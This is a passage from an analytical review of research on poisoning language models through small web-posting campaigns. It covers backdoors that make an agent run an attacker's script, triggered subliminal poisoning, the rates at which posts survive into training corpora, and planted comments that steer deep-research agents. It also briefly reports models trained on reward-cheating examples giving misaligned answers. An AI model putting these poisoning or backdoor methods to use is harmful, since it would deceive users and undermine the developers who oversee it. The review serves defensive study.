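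Redundancy greatly weakened the poison in the smaller refusal test. Four copies of the strongest example gave a success rate of 0%, while the four examples that were strongest individually gave 49%. When the researchers built the set one example at a time, adding whichever worked best with those already chosen, the rate rose to 76%. The four requests in that set were about the planet Earth, *Romeo and Juliet*, a proverb and recent news.

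Muhamed and colleagues also tried choosing examples by relevance, an estimate of how strongly each one pushes the model towards the target behaviour. In the larger refusal test, the nine most relevant examples succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time. Penalising similarity to examples already chosen raised the best result to 76%. Their explanation is that similar examples all push the model's parameters in the same direction, so the model doesn't learn to apply the behaviour to other kinds of request. However, choosing for dissimilarity alone worked worse than choosing for relevance alone.

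Variety alone is therefore not enough to make a set effective. Random sets usually cover several topics too, yet 82% of them in the smaller refusal test never triggered a refusal. Sets were also much weaker when a language model wrote the requests one at a time than when it wrote them as a group. People who write separately and never test their texts on a model would probably produce sets about as effective as an average random one.

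A more careful attacker could test texts on an open model first. Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets chosen for the Llama model and tried them on nine other models. The best of these sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for refusal and for compliance, and on four for the destructive command. So some of the advantage carries over even when the attacker doesn't know the target model.

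All of these experiments used fine-tuning, with poison making up between about 0.5% and 5% of the examples and the model training on each example 50 or 100 times. Models train on a post from the web far fewer times than that.

### Ordinary prose against imitated transcripts

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides the best evidence on varied documents in pretraining. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an outsider's script.

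The researchers used a language model to write the poisoned documents, choosing a topic and a style for each. The topics covered 20 technical domains, with 500 topics in each, and the styles included forum answers, changelogs and manual pages. Some documents stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, as if describing how a system works. Others imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command.

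They tested two triggers. The *rare string* was an odd run of punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The *ordinary string* was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | Poisoned text | 600M | 1.7B | 4B |
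|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | Prose | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string | Transcripts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | Prose | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Transcripts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single request. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 50.9% of individual attempts with the prose and ordinary string, and on 0.1% with the transcripts. Results also varied a lot between training runs. The 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model is an average of three runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

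The backdoor survived post-training on clean data almost intact. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after training on example conversations, 91.3% after training on safety preferences, and 92.7% after practice on command-line tasks. Company paths absent from the poisoned documents worked as well as those in them, so the model had learned something more general than a list of strings. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite an imitated response but don't correct a rule the model learned as a fact.

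This seems to conflict with the Citroën experiment, in which chat-style text kept a little of its effect after fine-tuning and unlabelled text kept none. But that difference was small enough to be noise. The agent experiment found a much larger difference, although it tested a backdoor. It is good evidence that a backdoor planted through ordinary prose can survive post-training, but weaker evidence that the effect of opinions in comment sections will last.

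The doses were also far larger than those in a low-volume campaign, since a poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. The researchers tried fewer documents in the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, training one model at each dose. With 32 attempts, the finished agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts at 50,000 documents, compared with the 1.4% already mentioned at 2,500. On a single attempt, the rate at 2,500 documents was 0.07%. The larger dose should not have done worse, so differences this small are probably noise, though the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

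Every run with 250 documents gave 0% after post-training, at all three model sizes. The ordinary string also failed with 2,500 documents in the two smaller models. The researchers did not test that dose with the ordinary string in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the full dose had worked best. Of the missing results, this one would matter most to a defender worried about a few thousand texts.

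None of these runs shows that variety caused the backdoor to work. Every poisoned model was trained on documents that varied in topic and style, and no comparison model was trained on the same number of near-copies. The comparison between prose and transcripts also changed both the format and the number of styles, since the prose came in 50 styles and the transcripts in 20.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

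The text around the poison can change what a model learns from it. Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference to how well poison worked, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the poison worked because of the clean data.

Their main experiment used *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no sign of it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, it never answered in German.

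Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone gave at most 4.0%.

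The bird-name experiment is more relevant to human trolls, who can't use subliminal learning because it depends on both models starting out the same. Its poison was 600 short exchanges in which Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). In the clean examples, other users asked the same thing and got names from the book that are still in use. The researchers then asked the model general questions, such as how many states the US has, and used another language model to judge whether the answers sounded like a 19th-century person.

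Qwen3-8B gave such answers to Michael 8.1% of the time without clean data and 71.9% of the time with 20,000 clean examples. But the judge was lenient. A person reread 220 of a second model's answers that the judge had marked as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the rest contained only scraps of old-fashioned language.

The clean data had to resemble the poison. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate back to 0%. Replacing half of them only weakened the effect.

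The effect also needed a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all of them, including those where it had exceeded 90%.

Finally, there had to be enough poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18.0% and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The threshold seemed to depend on the batch size. The model learned nothing from 500 poisoned lists in batches of 64 or fewer, where most batches contained no poison. Adding too much clean data had a similar result, because it diluted the poison.

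### A small regression that reproduces the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so the model could connect German with either. Clean examples show the task without German, so the trigger is the better predictor of German.

They model this with ridge regression, which fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let t be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and g the part it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fit minimises

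n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q × n_c)t² + c × g²

The first term is the loss from failing to reproduce the trait on poisoned examples. The second is the loss from showing it on the task alone, and the third is the loss from tying it to the trigger. *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical apart from the trigger. The penalty works like adding *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, none of them showing the trait. *c* is much larger than *a* because a name is a small part of a prompt, so the model has to change more to react to it.

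At the minimum, n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q × n_c)t = c × g. Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. Only the ratios matter, so we can divide every count by 50, giving a = 1 and c = 30. The 5,000 poisoned lists become 100, and the 100,000 clean ones become 2,000. The table assumes that the clean examples match the poisoned ones (q = 1).

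| Poisoned | Clean | Attributed to trigger (g) | Attributed to task (t) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only g affects the answer. In the first row, the model has learned the trait almost completely but has tied it to number lists, so it seems clean in conversation. In the third row, it has moved nearly all of what it learned to the name. The last row shows why an attack needs a minimum amount of poison. With ten poisoned examples, g cannot exceed 25%, however much clean data there is. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), g stays at 3% in the first three rows.

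The formula gives a share of the trait, not a percentage of German answers. It implies that poison alone should never work, but a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The formula also doesn't model batches, so it can't account for the effect of batch size.

### Testing suspicious texts

A developer who fine-tunes a small model on 250 suspicious posts and sees nothing odd has not shown that the posts are harmless. They might have an effect once the model is also trained on thousands of ordinary posts of the same kind, which a web corpus would contain without any help from the attacker.

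Safety tests can miss harmful behaviour in the same way. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at a task's scoring rule, each with an instruction to focus only on passing the grader, then asked it unrelated questions with the same instruction. The model gave misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice, 6.7% of the time when trained only on the cheating examples, compared with 4.3% without this training. The rate rose to 15.7% when honest answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the data.

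A better test would mix the suspicious posts with many ordinary ones from the same forum, then compare the model's answers with and without whatever the suspicious posts have in common, such as a product name. It would also try several proportions of suspicious posts. When Clarke and colleagues kept the German experiment at 30,000 examples, the rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of them were poisoned, and zero when all or none were. A repeat with the same mixture gave only 36.7%, so testing a single proportion could easily mislead.

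Testing a small sample of the posts could also mislead. Muhamed and colleagues built a set of four examples one at a time. The first two had no effect, so a developer who tested only those would have cleared them, but three worked 33% of the time and all four worked 76%.

Adding clean data does not reliably stop the attacks either. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data in their smaller tests, the attacks failed completely if the model processed all its training data before each update. With the small batches developers normally use, attack success still reached 71% in some runs.

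### Beliefs, and posts written by hand

A comparison by Clarke and colleagues suggests that clean data may dilute an untriggered change while leaving a triggered one in place. They fine-tuned a model on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 clean, general examples cut that to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger and the same clean data was added, 49% to 54% of answers to prompts containing the trigger were still misaligned.

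For a belief about a named thing, the name could act as a trigger. Thousands of ordinary reviews of other kettles differ from the Harrow posts only in the name and the praise, so they might help a model connect the praise with Harrow. Genuine reviews of Citroën would not provide that contrast, because they also contain the name. This reasoning extrapolates from fine-tuning, since Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where nearly every batch would contain none of a few hundred poisoned texts.

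There is better evidence that a planted belief can outlast its original wording. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that beliefs poisoned during continued pretraining persisted when the researchers changed the question format, and carried over more weakly into other languages. Graf and colleagues tested the effect of rephrasing web pages with a language model before training. Planted claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3% of documents, while an artificial trigger string survived in 6.7%. Rephrasing may therefore remove the crudest backdoors but leave most planted opinions in place.

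It's harder to say whether human-written posts would work as well as the machine-written documents in these experiments. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated most of the machine-written documents used to implant false facts as highly synthetic, and revising them barely changed its ratings. If models learn less from text that looks artificial, real posts could be more effective. But people digress, hedge and forget to make the point. Every document in the agent experiment was written to include the trigger and the command, whereas a post that mentions the Harrow kettle only in passing may teach a model very little about it.

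## Measurements of how much posted text reaches a training corpus

The training experiments started with poison already in the data, but a post on the public web has to reach the data first. It has to stay on a page until a crawler fetches it, software has to extract it with the rest of the page's text, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. Because losses compound across these stages, very few posts may be left even if the odds at each stage look reasonable.

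### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Much early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get text or images into a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied two ways an attacker could do this.

The first route was to buy expired domains that image datasets still linked to. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied. They bought a few domains for each dataset, served no images, and logged over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had tried this. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. This route matters less for text, because archives such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves.

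The second route was Wikipedia. Its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, forbids crawling the live site and publishes periodic snapshots for download instead. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. In 2022 the software went through English articles in a fixed order twice a month, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. From the accuracy of their predictions and the time reversions took, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

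Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and rate limits to stop anyone from altering 6.5% of Wikipedia. For a small campaign, the figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit reaches a snapshot, which means about 16 of 250 edits would get in. The figure applies only to edits that somebody reverts. A plausible edit that nobody questions stays in every later snapshot, and the researchers accept that their proposed fixes, such as copying articles in random order or holding a snapshot for a day of review, would not catch it.

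Wikimedia has since changed the process. Staff confirmed on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, that they had stopped the mid-month run due on 20 January 2026, which leaves attackers fewer chances. The *Wikimedia Downloads* page now marks the old dumps as deprecated and offers new exports. Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes these exports as coming from a stored history of page content. This could let Wikimedia leave out edits that editors soon reverted, but it's unclear whether the exports do so.

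Developers don't always use a recent snapshot either. The Wikipedia text in *Olmo 3* dates from March 2023, so no later edit could have reached that part of the corpus.

### From a comment to the corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data pool. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, a method for estimating inclusion probability on ordinary websites, and applied it to comment sections. It multiplies three probabilities:

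P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of the pages with comments, they replaced the comments with their own short texts, then extracted the text with the same program that the Olmo developers used. The planted comments survived extraction 71.9% of the time. The researchers then ran the pages through the Olmo filters, and 5.5% of the pages passed.

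0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The table follows 100,000 crawled pages through these stages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 100,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocklists | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page is in English | 40.4% | 284 |
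| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The content of a comment had little effect on whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

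Removing duplicate documents made no difference to the result, but a sample from a single crawl contains few repeat copies, whereas the Olmo developers combined many crawls. Their duplicate removal still probably gives little protection, because they kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies, and that page is the most likely to contain a new comment.

Advertisements did not work as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text adverts. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a browser, most adverts were in separate frames that text extraction cannot read. None of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

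Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the test described earlier, about two-thirds of planted opinions survived rewriting, but few triggers did. Passages of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. In the poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but most of the backdoors would have been broken because the trigger was lost. Rewriting may also weaken some of the opinions it preserves. Only 34.3% of the documents kept a planted opinion in its original question-and-answer form, which retained slightly more of its effect after fine-tuning than unlabelled text did in the training experiments.

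The 0.13% figure is rough. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them, so they could not measure how many comments a moderator or spam filter would delete. They looked for comments in static pages, which don't show whether a site would accept a new one. In a larger count, only about 23% of pages with comment software had forms that accepted posts without an account. That would hinder a simple bot more than a troll farm, whose staff can register. These problems all make the estimate too high. The method also starts with pages already in the crawl, so it leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits the page.

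### What happens to 250 posts

If 0.13% of posted texts reach the corpus, a group would have to post about 190,000 texts to get 250 in. A group that wrote and posted 250 texts by hand would get an average of about 0.33 texts into the corpus, with only about a 28% chance of getting in at least one.

The 0.13% figure understates the group's chances, because it is the probability for someone who picks pages at random, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments. People would skip those pages. If they posted only on crawled pages with comments, the probability would be 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. If they also chose only English-language pages, the language filter would drop out of the calculation and the probability would rise to roughly 10%, provided the other filters treat all languages alike.

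| Where people post | Inclusion probability | Included, from 250 posts | Posts needed for 250 included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page | 0.13% | 0.3 | 190,000 |
| Crawled pages with comments | 4% | 10 | 6,300 |
| Crawled English pages with comments | about 10% | 24 | 2,600 |

A low-volume campaign could reach the figure in the last row, at least before moderators delete anything. But 250 comments of average length contain only about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment, so a campaign of short comments might need far more than 250.

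Repetition could make up some of the difference. The Olmo developers repeated their highest-quality web pages up to seven times in the training mixture, so a comment on one of those pages would be repeated too. They trained their quality classifier partly on a collection of Reddit answers, so it may favour pages where people explain things clearly to strangers.

### Poison in real crawls

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched real corpora for material deliberately planted with tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves machine-made text and code with deliberate errors. Others, known as tarpits, trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages.

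The researchers found eight public addresses that Reddit users had described as serving such material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of it, all from three of the eight addresses. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one needed a browser to display its text, one returned only "too many requests" errors, one served ordinary blog pages, and one did not appear in Common Crawl's records.

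Duplicate removal worked well against repeated pages. One tarpit reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, and its 179 captures contained 55 different documents. The other two sources generated new text for nearly every address, so their 525 captures contained 509 different documents.

The researchers then searched FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, for pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 of these pages, and the parts of FineWeb covering those crawls contained one of them, or 2.8%. This is close to the 3.0% the researchers had predicted by running stored pages from the tarpit through a copy of FineWeb's filters. The match is encouraging for estimates like HalfLife, but a single page is very weak evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%.

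In their comparison of three public pipelines, the share of documents that survived from start to finish depended heavily on the developer. The table gives the share for each pipeline.

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text | Nepenthes text | Unfiltered web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The same poisoned text was about 500 times as likely to pass C4's filters as DCLM's. It passed the C4 and FineWeb filters more often than ordinary pages did, mainly because it was in English and only 28% of the unfiltered pages were. HalfLife's 5.5% comes from a single pipeline, so another developer's figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. The largest AI companies have not made their filters public, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for them.

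### How heavily corpora use forums and wikis

If a campaign puts a few hundred posts on random pages, most of them will not reach a training corpus. Posts are more likely to reach one if they are on sites that developers deliberately collect, such as large forums and wikis.

Most figures for Wikipedia's share of training data describe the first and largest stage of pretraining, where that share is tiny. Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, a stage known as midtraining, and Wikipedia's share is much larger there. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces figures for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in which Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up between 3.6% and 7.1% of the midtraining samples. The largest sample included them four times. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a small model for classifying and searching text, reports that English Wikipedia rose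 from 0.1% of the tokens in the first training stage to 2.2% in the second and 3.4% in the third.

The 125-billion-token research corpus in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) included about 4.2 billion tokens (3.4%) from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Another 0.6% came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums.

Olmo 3's midtraining data includes text from both kinds of site, but in rewritten form. Of its 100 billion tokens, 5.9% are multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit posts and comments, and 3% are questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. The developers used 101 million of the 370 million Reddit questions in their pool, so each had about a 27% chance of inclusion, around 200 times HalfLife's overall figure for comments. The 27% doesn't apply to Reddit posts in general. The developers chose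 only forums on academic subjects, so a review of the Harrow kettle would probably never have qualified, and they don't report what share of posts became questions.

Rewriting should remove most odd triggers from these posts. A false claim might be more likely to survive, since the rewriting model could present it as the correct answer to a question. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be worth doing because *Olmo 3* cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

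Code in public repositories is also included at a high rate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. People had found faults in about two-thirds of a sample of the poisoned code. The test assumed that the code was already in a public repository that the model's developers collect.

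Companies can also license text directly, which avoids the uncertainty of crawling. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, announced partnerships with Amazon and others in January 2026, and it has a three-year agreement with the French developer Mistral AI. Google's agreement with Reddit was worth roughly $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports in July that Reddit would not extend the agreement. In August, The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) described a record fall in Reddit's shares after the company announced no new AI deals. These agreements show that developers value forum text, but they don't show how much of it developers train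 on.

Many other sites are blocking Common Crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. The educational quality of newer crawls had not fallen. However, if established publishers keep blocking the crawler, sites where anyone can post may make up a larger share of the crawl.

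Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state media in the FineWeb corpora, counting both public broadcasters and government-controlled outlets. In English, government-controlled outlets rose from 39% of state media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the latest jump to independent outlets blocking crawlers. All state media still made up only 0.19% of English pages.

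### Why smaller languages are more exposed

In languages with less text online, a few sources can supply much of the corpus. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Russia's state outlets publish far more pages than Belarus's, but they make up a smaller share because there is much more other text in Russian.

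Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to poison than the English one. When Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than English. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the timing of its snapshot is easier to predict. Some small Wikipedias also have fewer moderators, and multilingual corpora tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do.

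This matters most to developers building models for a particular language, who have less text to choose from and may be reluctant to filter it strictly. It doesn't affect a corpus such as Olmo 3's main web collection, which discards non-English pages.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained on about 1.35 billion tokens of Tamil written in Latin letters, as people often type it online. People wrote only about 20 million of those tokens, and the rest came from machine translation and other models. Two thousand 200-word posts, or about 520,000 tokens at the English rate of tokens per word, would equal 2.6% of the human-written text. In the Olmo 3 mixture, they would be about 0.00001% of the total. The difference probably matters more for a planted opinion than for an invented trigger, because the opinion would compete with far fewer genuine texts in the Tamil data.

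## What studies of deployed chatbots show

Chatbots in public use have repeated planted claims more than once. In the cases where the route is known, the chatbot found the claim by searching the web. No public case found so far shows that a small, human-written campaign changed a deployed model in training. This is only weak evidence that none has, because hardly anyone has run a test that could detect such a change.

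### The president who died of rabies

The closest thing to a public, human-written poisoning campaign is r/PoisonAI, a Reddit community that began in January 2026 and invents news in the hope that AI models will pick it up. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that it has 45,000 subscribers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports 46,000 followers but calls it "r/poison", although a Reddit spokesperson quoted in the article uses the correct name. The number of members who write posts is not reported in either article and is probably far smaller.

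Most of the posts push different falsehoods, so the community is not running one campaign with hundreds of texts behind a single claim. One post announced that the US drug regulator had ruled vanilla soy lattes to be three-bean soup, and another that the video game *GTA VI* had sold out until 2030. The false story that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, which Dellinger describes as a favourite joke among members, came closer to a single campaign. One post added that Vance had bitten Donald Trump, that Trump had died on 7 June 2026, and that Vance was 205 years old.

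A site called WKNA49 then ran the story as news. By 25 June, the AI summary at the top of DuckDuckGo's search results stated that Trump had died. Tom's Guide reported that the summary drew on Reddit, but according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. The Reddit posts therefore probably reached the summary indirectly, through the WKNA49 article.

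The false claim probably reached the answer through web retrieval rather than training data. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that the feature scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them, with links to one or two. The claim was also less than three weeks old. DuckDuckGo said that the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and quickly fixed the result. It is unlikely to have done so by retraining, since it relies on models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Yet the OECD labels the case data poisoning in the title of its incident entry, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). Counts of poisoning incidents based on such databases will therefore include cases like this one.

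Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/PoisonAI because the community "is clearly satire", which its current policy would not generally treat as misleading. That rule seems sensible for human readers, since few would believe that a vice president is 205 years old. But it also lets a group keep false text online by making it absurd, and software that summarises web pages may fail to detect the satire.

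### Marketing posts

When the moderators of r/biohackers announced a ban on sellers of peptides and hormone treatments, they told members that companies were using the forum for "AEO", or answer engine optimisation, which means writing text so that AI search tools will repeat it. Reddit is a logical choice because, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), company executives and outside studies both put it among the sources that chatbots cite most.

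404 Media reported that the moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use, so it's unclear how many of the unwanted posts came from companies. No one compared chatbots' answers before and after the posts appeared. The case is good evidence that marketers are trying to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that they succeeded by either route.

Governments buy the same service. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake US think tank, which an advertising firm built with nearly a million dollars of Israeli government money. In nine days, the site published about a hundred reports without bylines, 73 of them within two days.

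This would count as a low-volume campaign by number of documents, although the pace suggests that a machine did much of the writing. But the reports ran to more than half a million words, or roughly 650,000 tokens, which is more text than in the 250 gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used. They were all on a single site, so a developer who knew about it could exclude them with one blocklist entry. The column warns that text like this becomes part of a model's training data, where readers can no longer trace it to a source. That could happen, but the column cites no test of whether it did.

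### Thirteen words on the right page

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), from Cornell Tech, provides the best measurement of how a forum comment can affect AI search. The researchers tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which split a user's question into many web searches and write a report from the results. They asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

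Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The agents kept retrieving the same pages when the wording of the question changed. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. A marketer therefore only needs to find a page that the agent retrieves repeatedly, without guessing what a user will ask.

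The researchers posted nothing online. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine, and whenever a chosen page came up, it added about 13 words to the short extract that the search engine showed. The words promoted something that did not exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin. An agent can only repeat the name if its searches turn up the page, so

P(report names it) = P(agent sees the planted text) × P(report names it, once seen)

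The table gives these rates for each agent with one altered page per topic.

| Agent | Saw the planted text | Named the invention, once seen | Named it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The agents never named the invention in their reports unless they had seen the planted text. The study is one of the few that cleanly separate the effects of retrieval from those of training, because only the pages changed, not the models. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, they still named the invention in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they saw the planted text.

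Agents that had seen the planted text recommended an invented roadside assistance company 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. After learning of the trouble on supplement forums, they also tested 460 questions adapted from such communities. The agent saw the planted text for 99 questions and named a non-existent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total.

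These figures may be too high for the real world, because the planted text did not have to pass moderation or be indexed by a search engine. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be harder to mislead. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov could not alter what commercial agents retrieve, so they only counted citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure could differ greatly between products.

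Getting 250 comments about the Harrow kettle into a training corpus would take around 2,600 posts, even on well-chosen pages. One comment on the right thread could influence AI search within days, but the effect ends when a moderator deletes the comment. I expect most marketers to target AI search because it takes less work, which may partly explain why the field evidence is so lopsided.

### Did the Pravda network "groom" chatbots?

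Unlike r/PoisonAI, which relies on separately written jokes, the Pravda network republishes millions of articles. Researchers and others disagree about whether it has "groomed" chatbots, partly because the word has two definitions. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, describes grooming as training language models to reproduce manipulative narratives. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) defines it as planting coordinated false claims on the web to influence chatbots and models connected to search. Under the second definition, a chatbot that repeats a Pravda page it found through search counts as groomed even if its training data contained nothing from the network.

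Most of the argument began with NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, which found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they mentioned it only to flag it as disinformation.

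For their own audit, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers did both, citing the Pravda site as support for the false claim.

None of the 96 answers to three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, linked to Pravda. The five questions taken from NewsGuard produced links in 14 of 160 answers, and five more, written to match details found only in Pravda stories, produced them in 20 of 160. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to data voids. They doubt that the network deliberately targets them, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

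The researchers also argue that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions. That inference is weak for grooming through training data, because the theorem by Hardt and colleagues implies that poisoned training data would also show up first on obscure subjects, where little contradicts it. The links themselves are better evidence of retrieval, since chatbots often make up web addresses when they haven't retrieved a page, and the researchers found no made-up ones.

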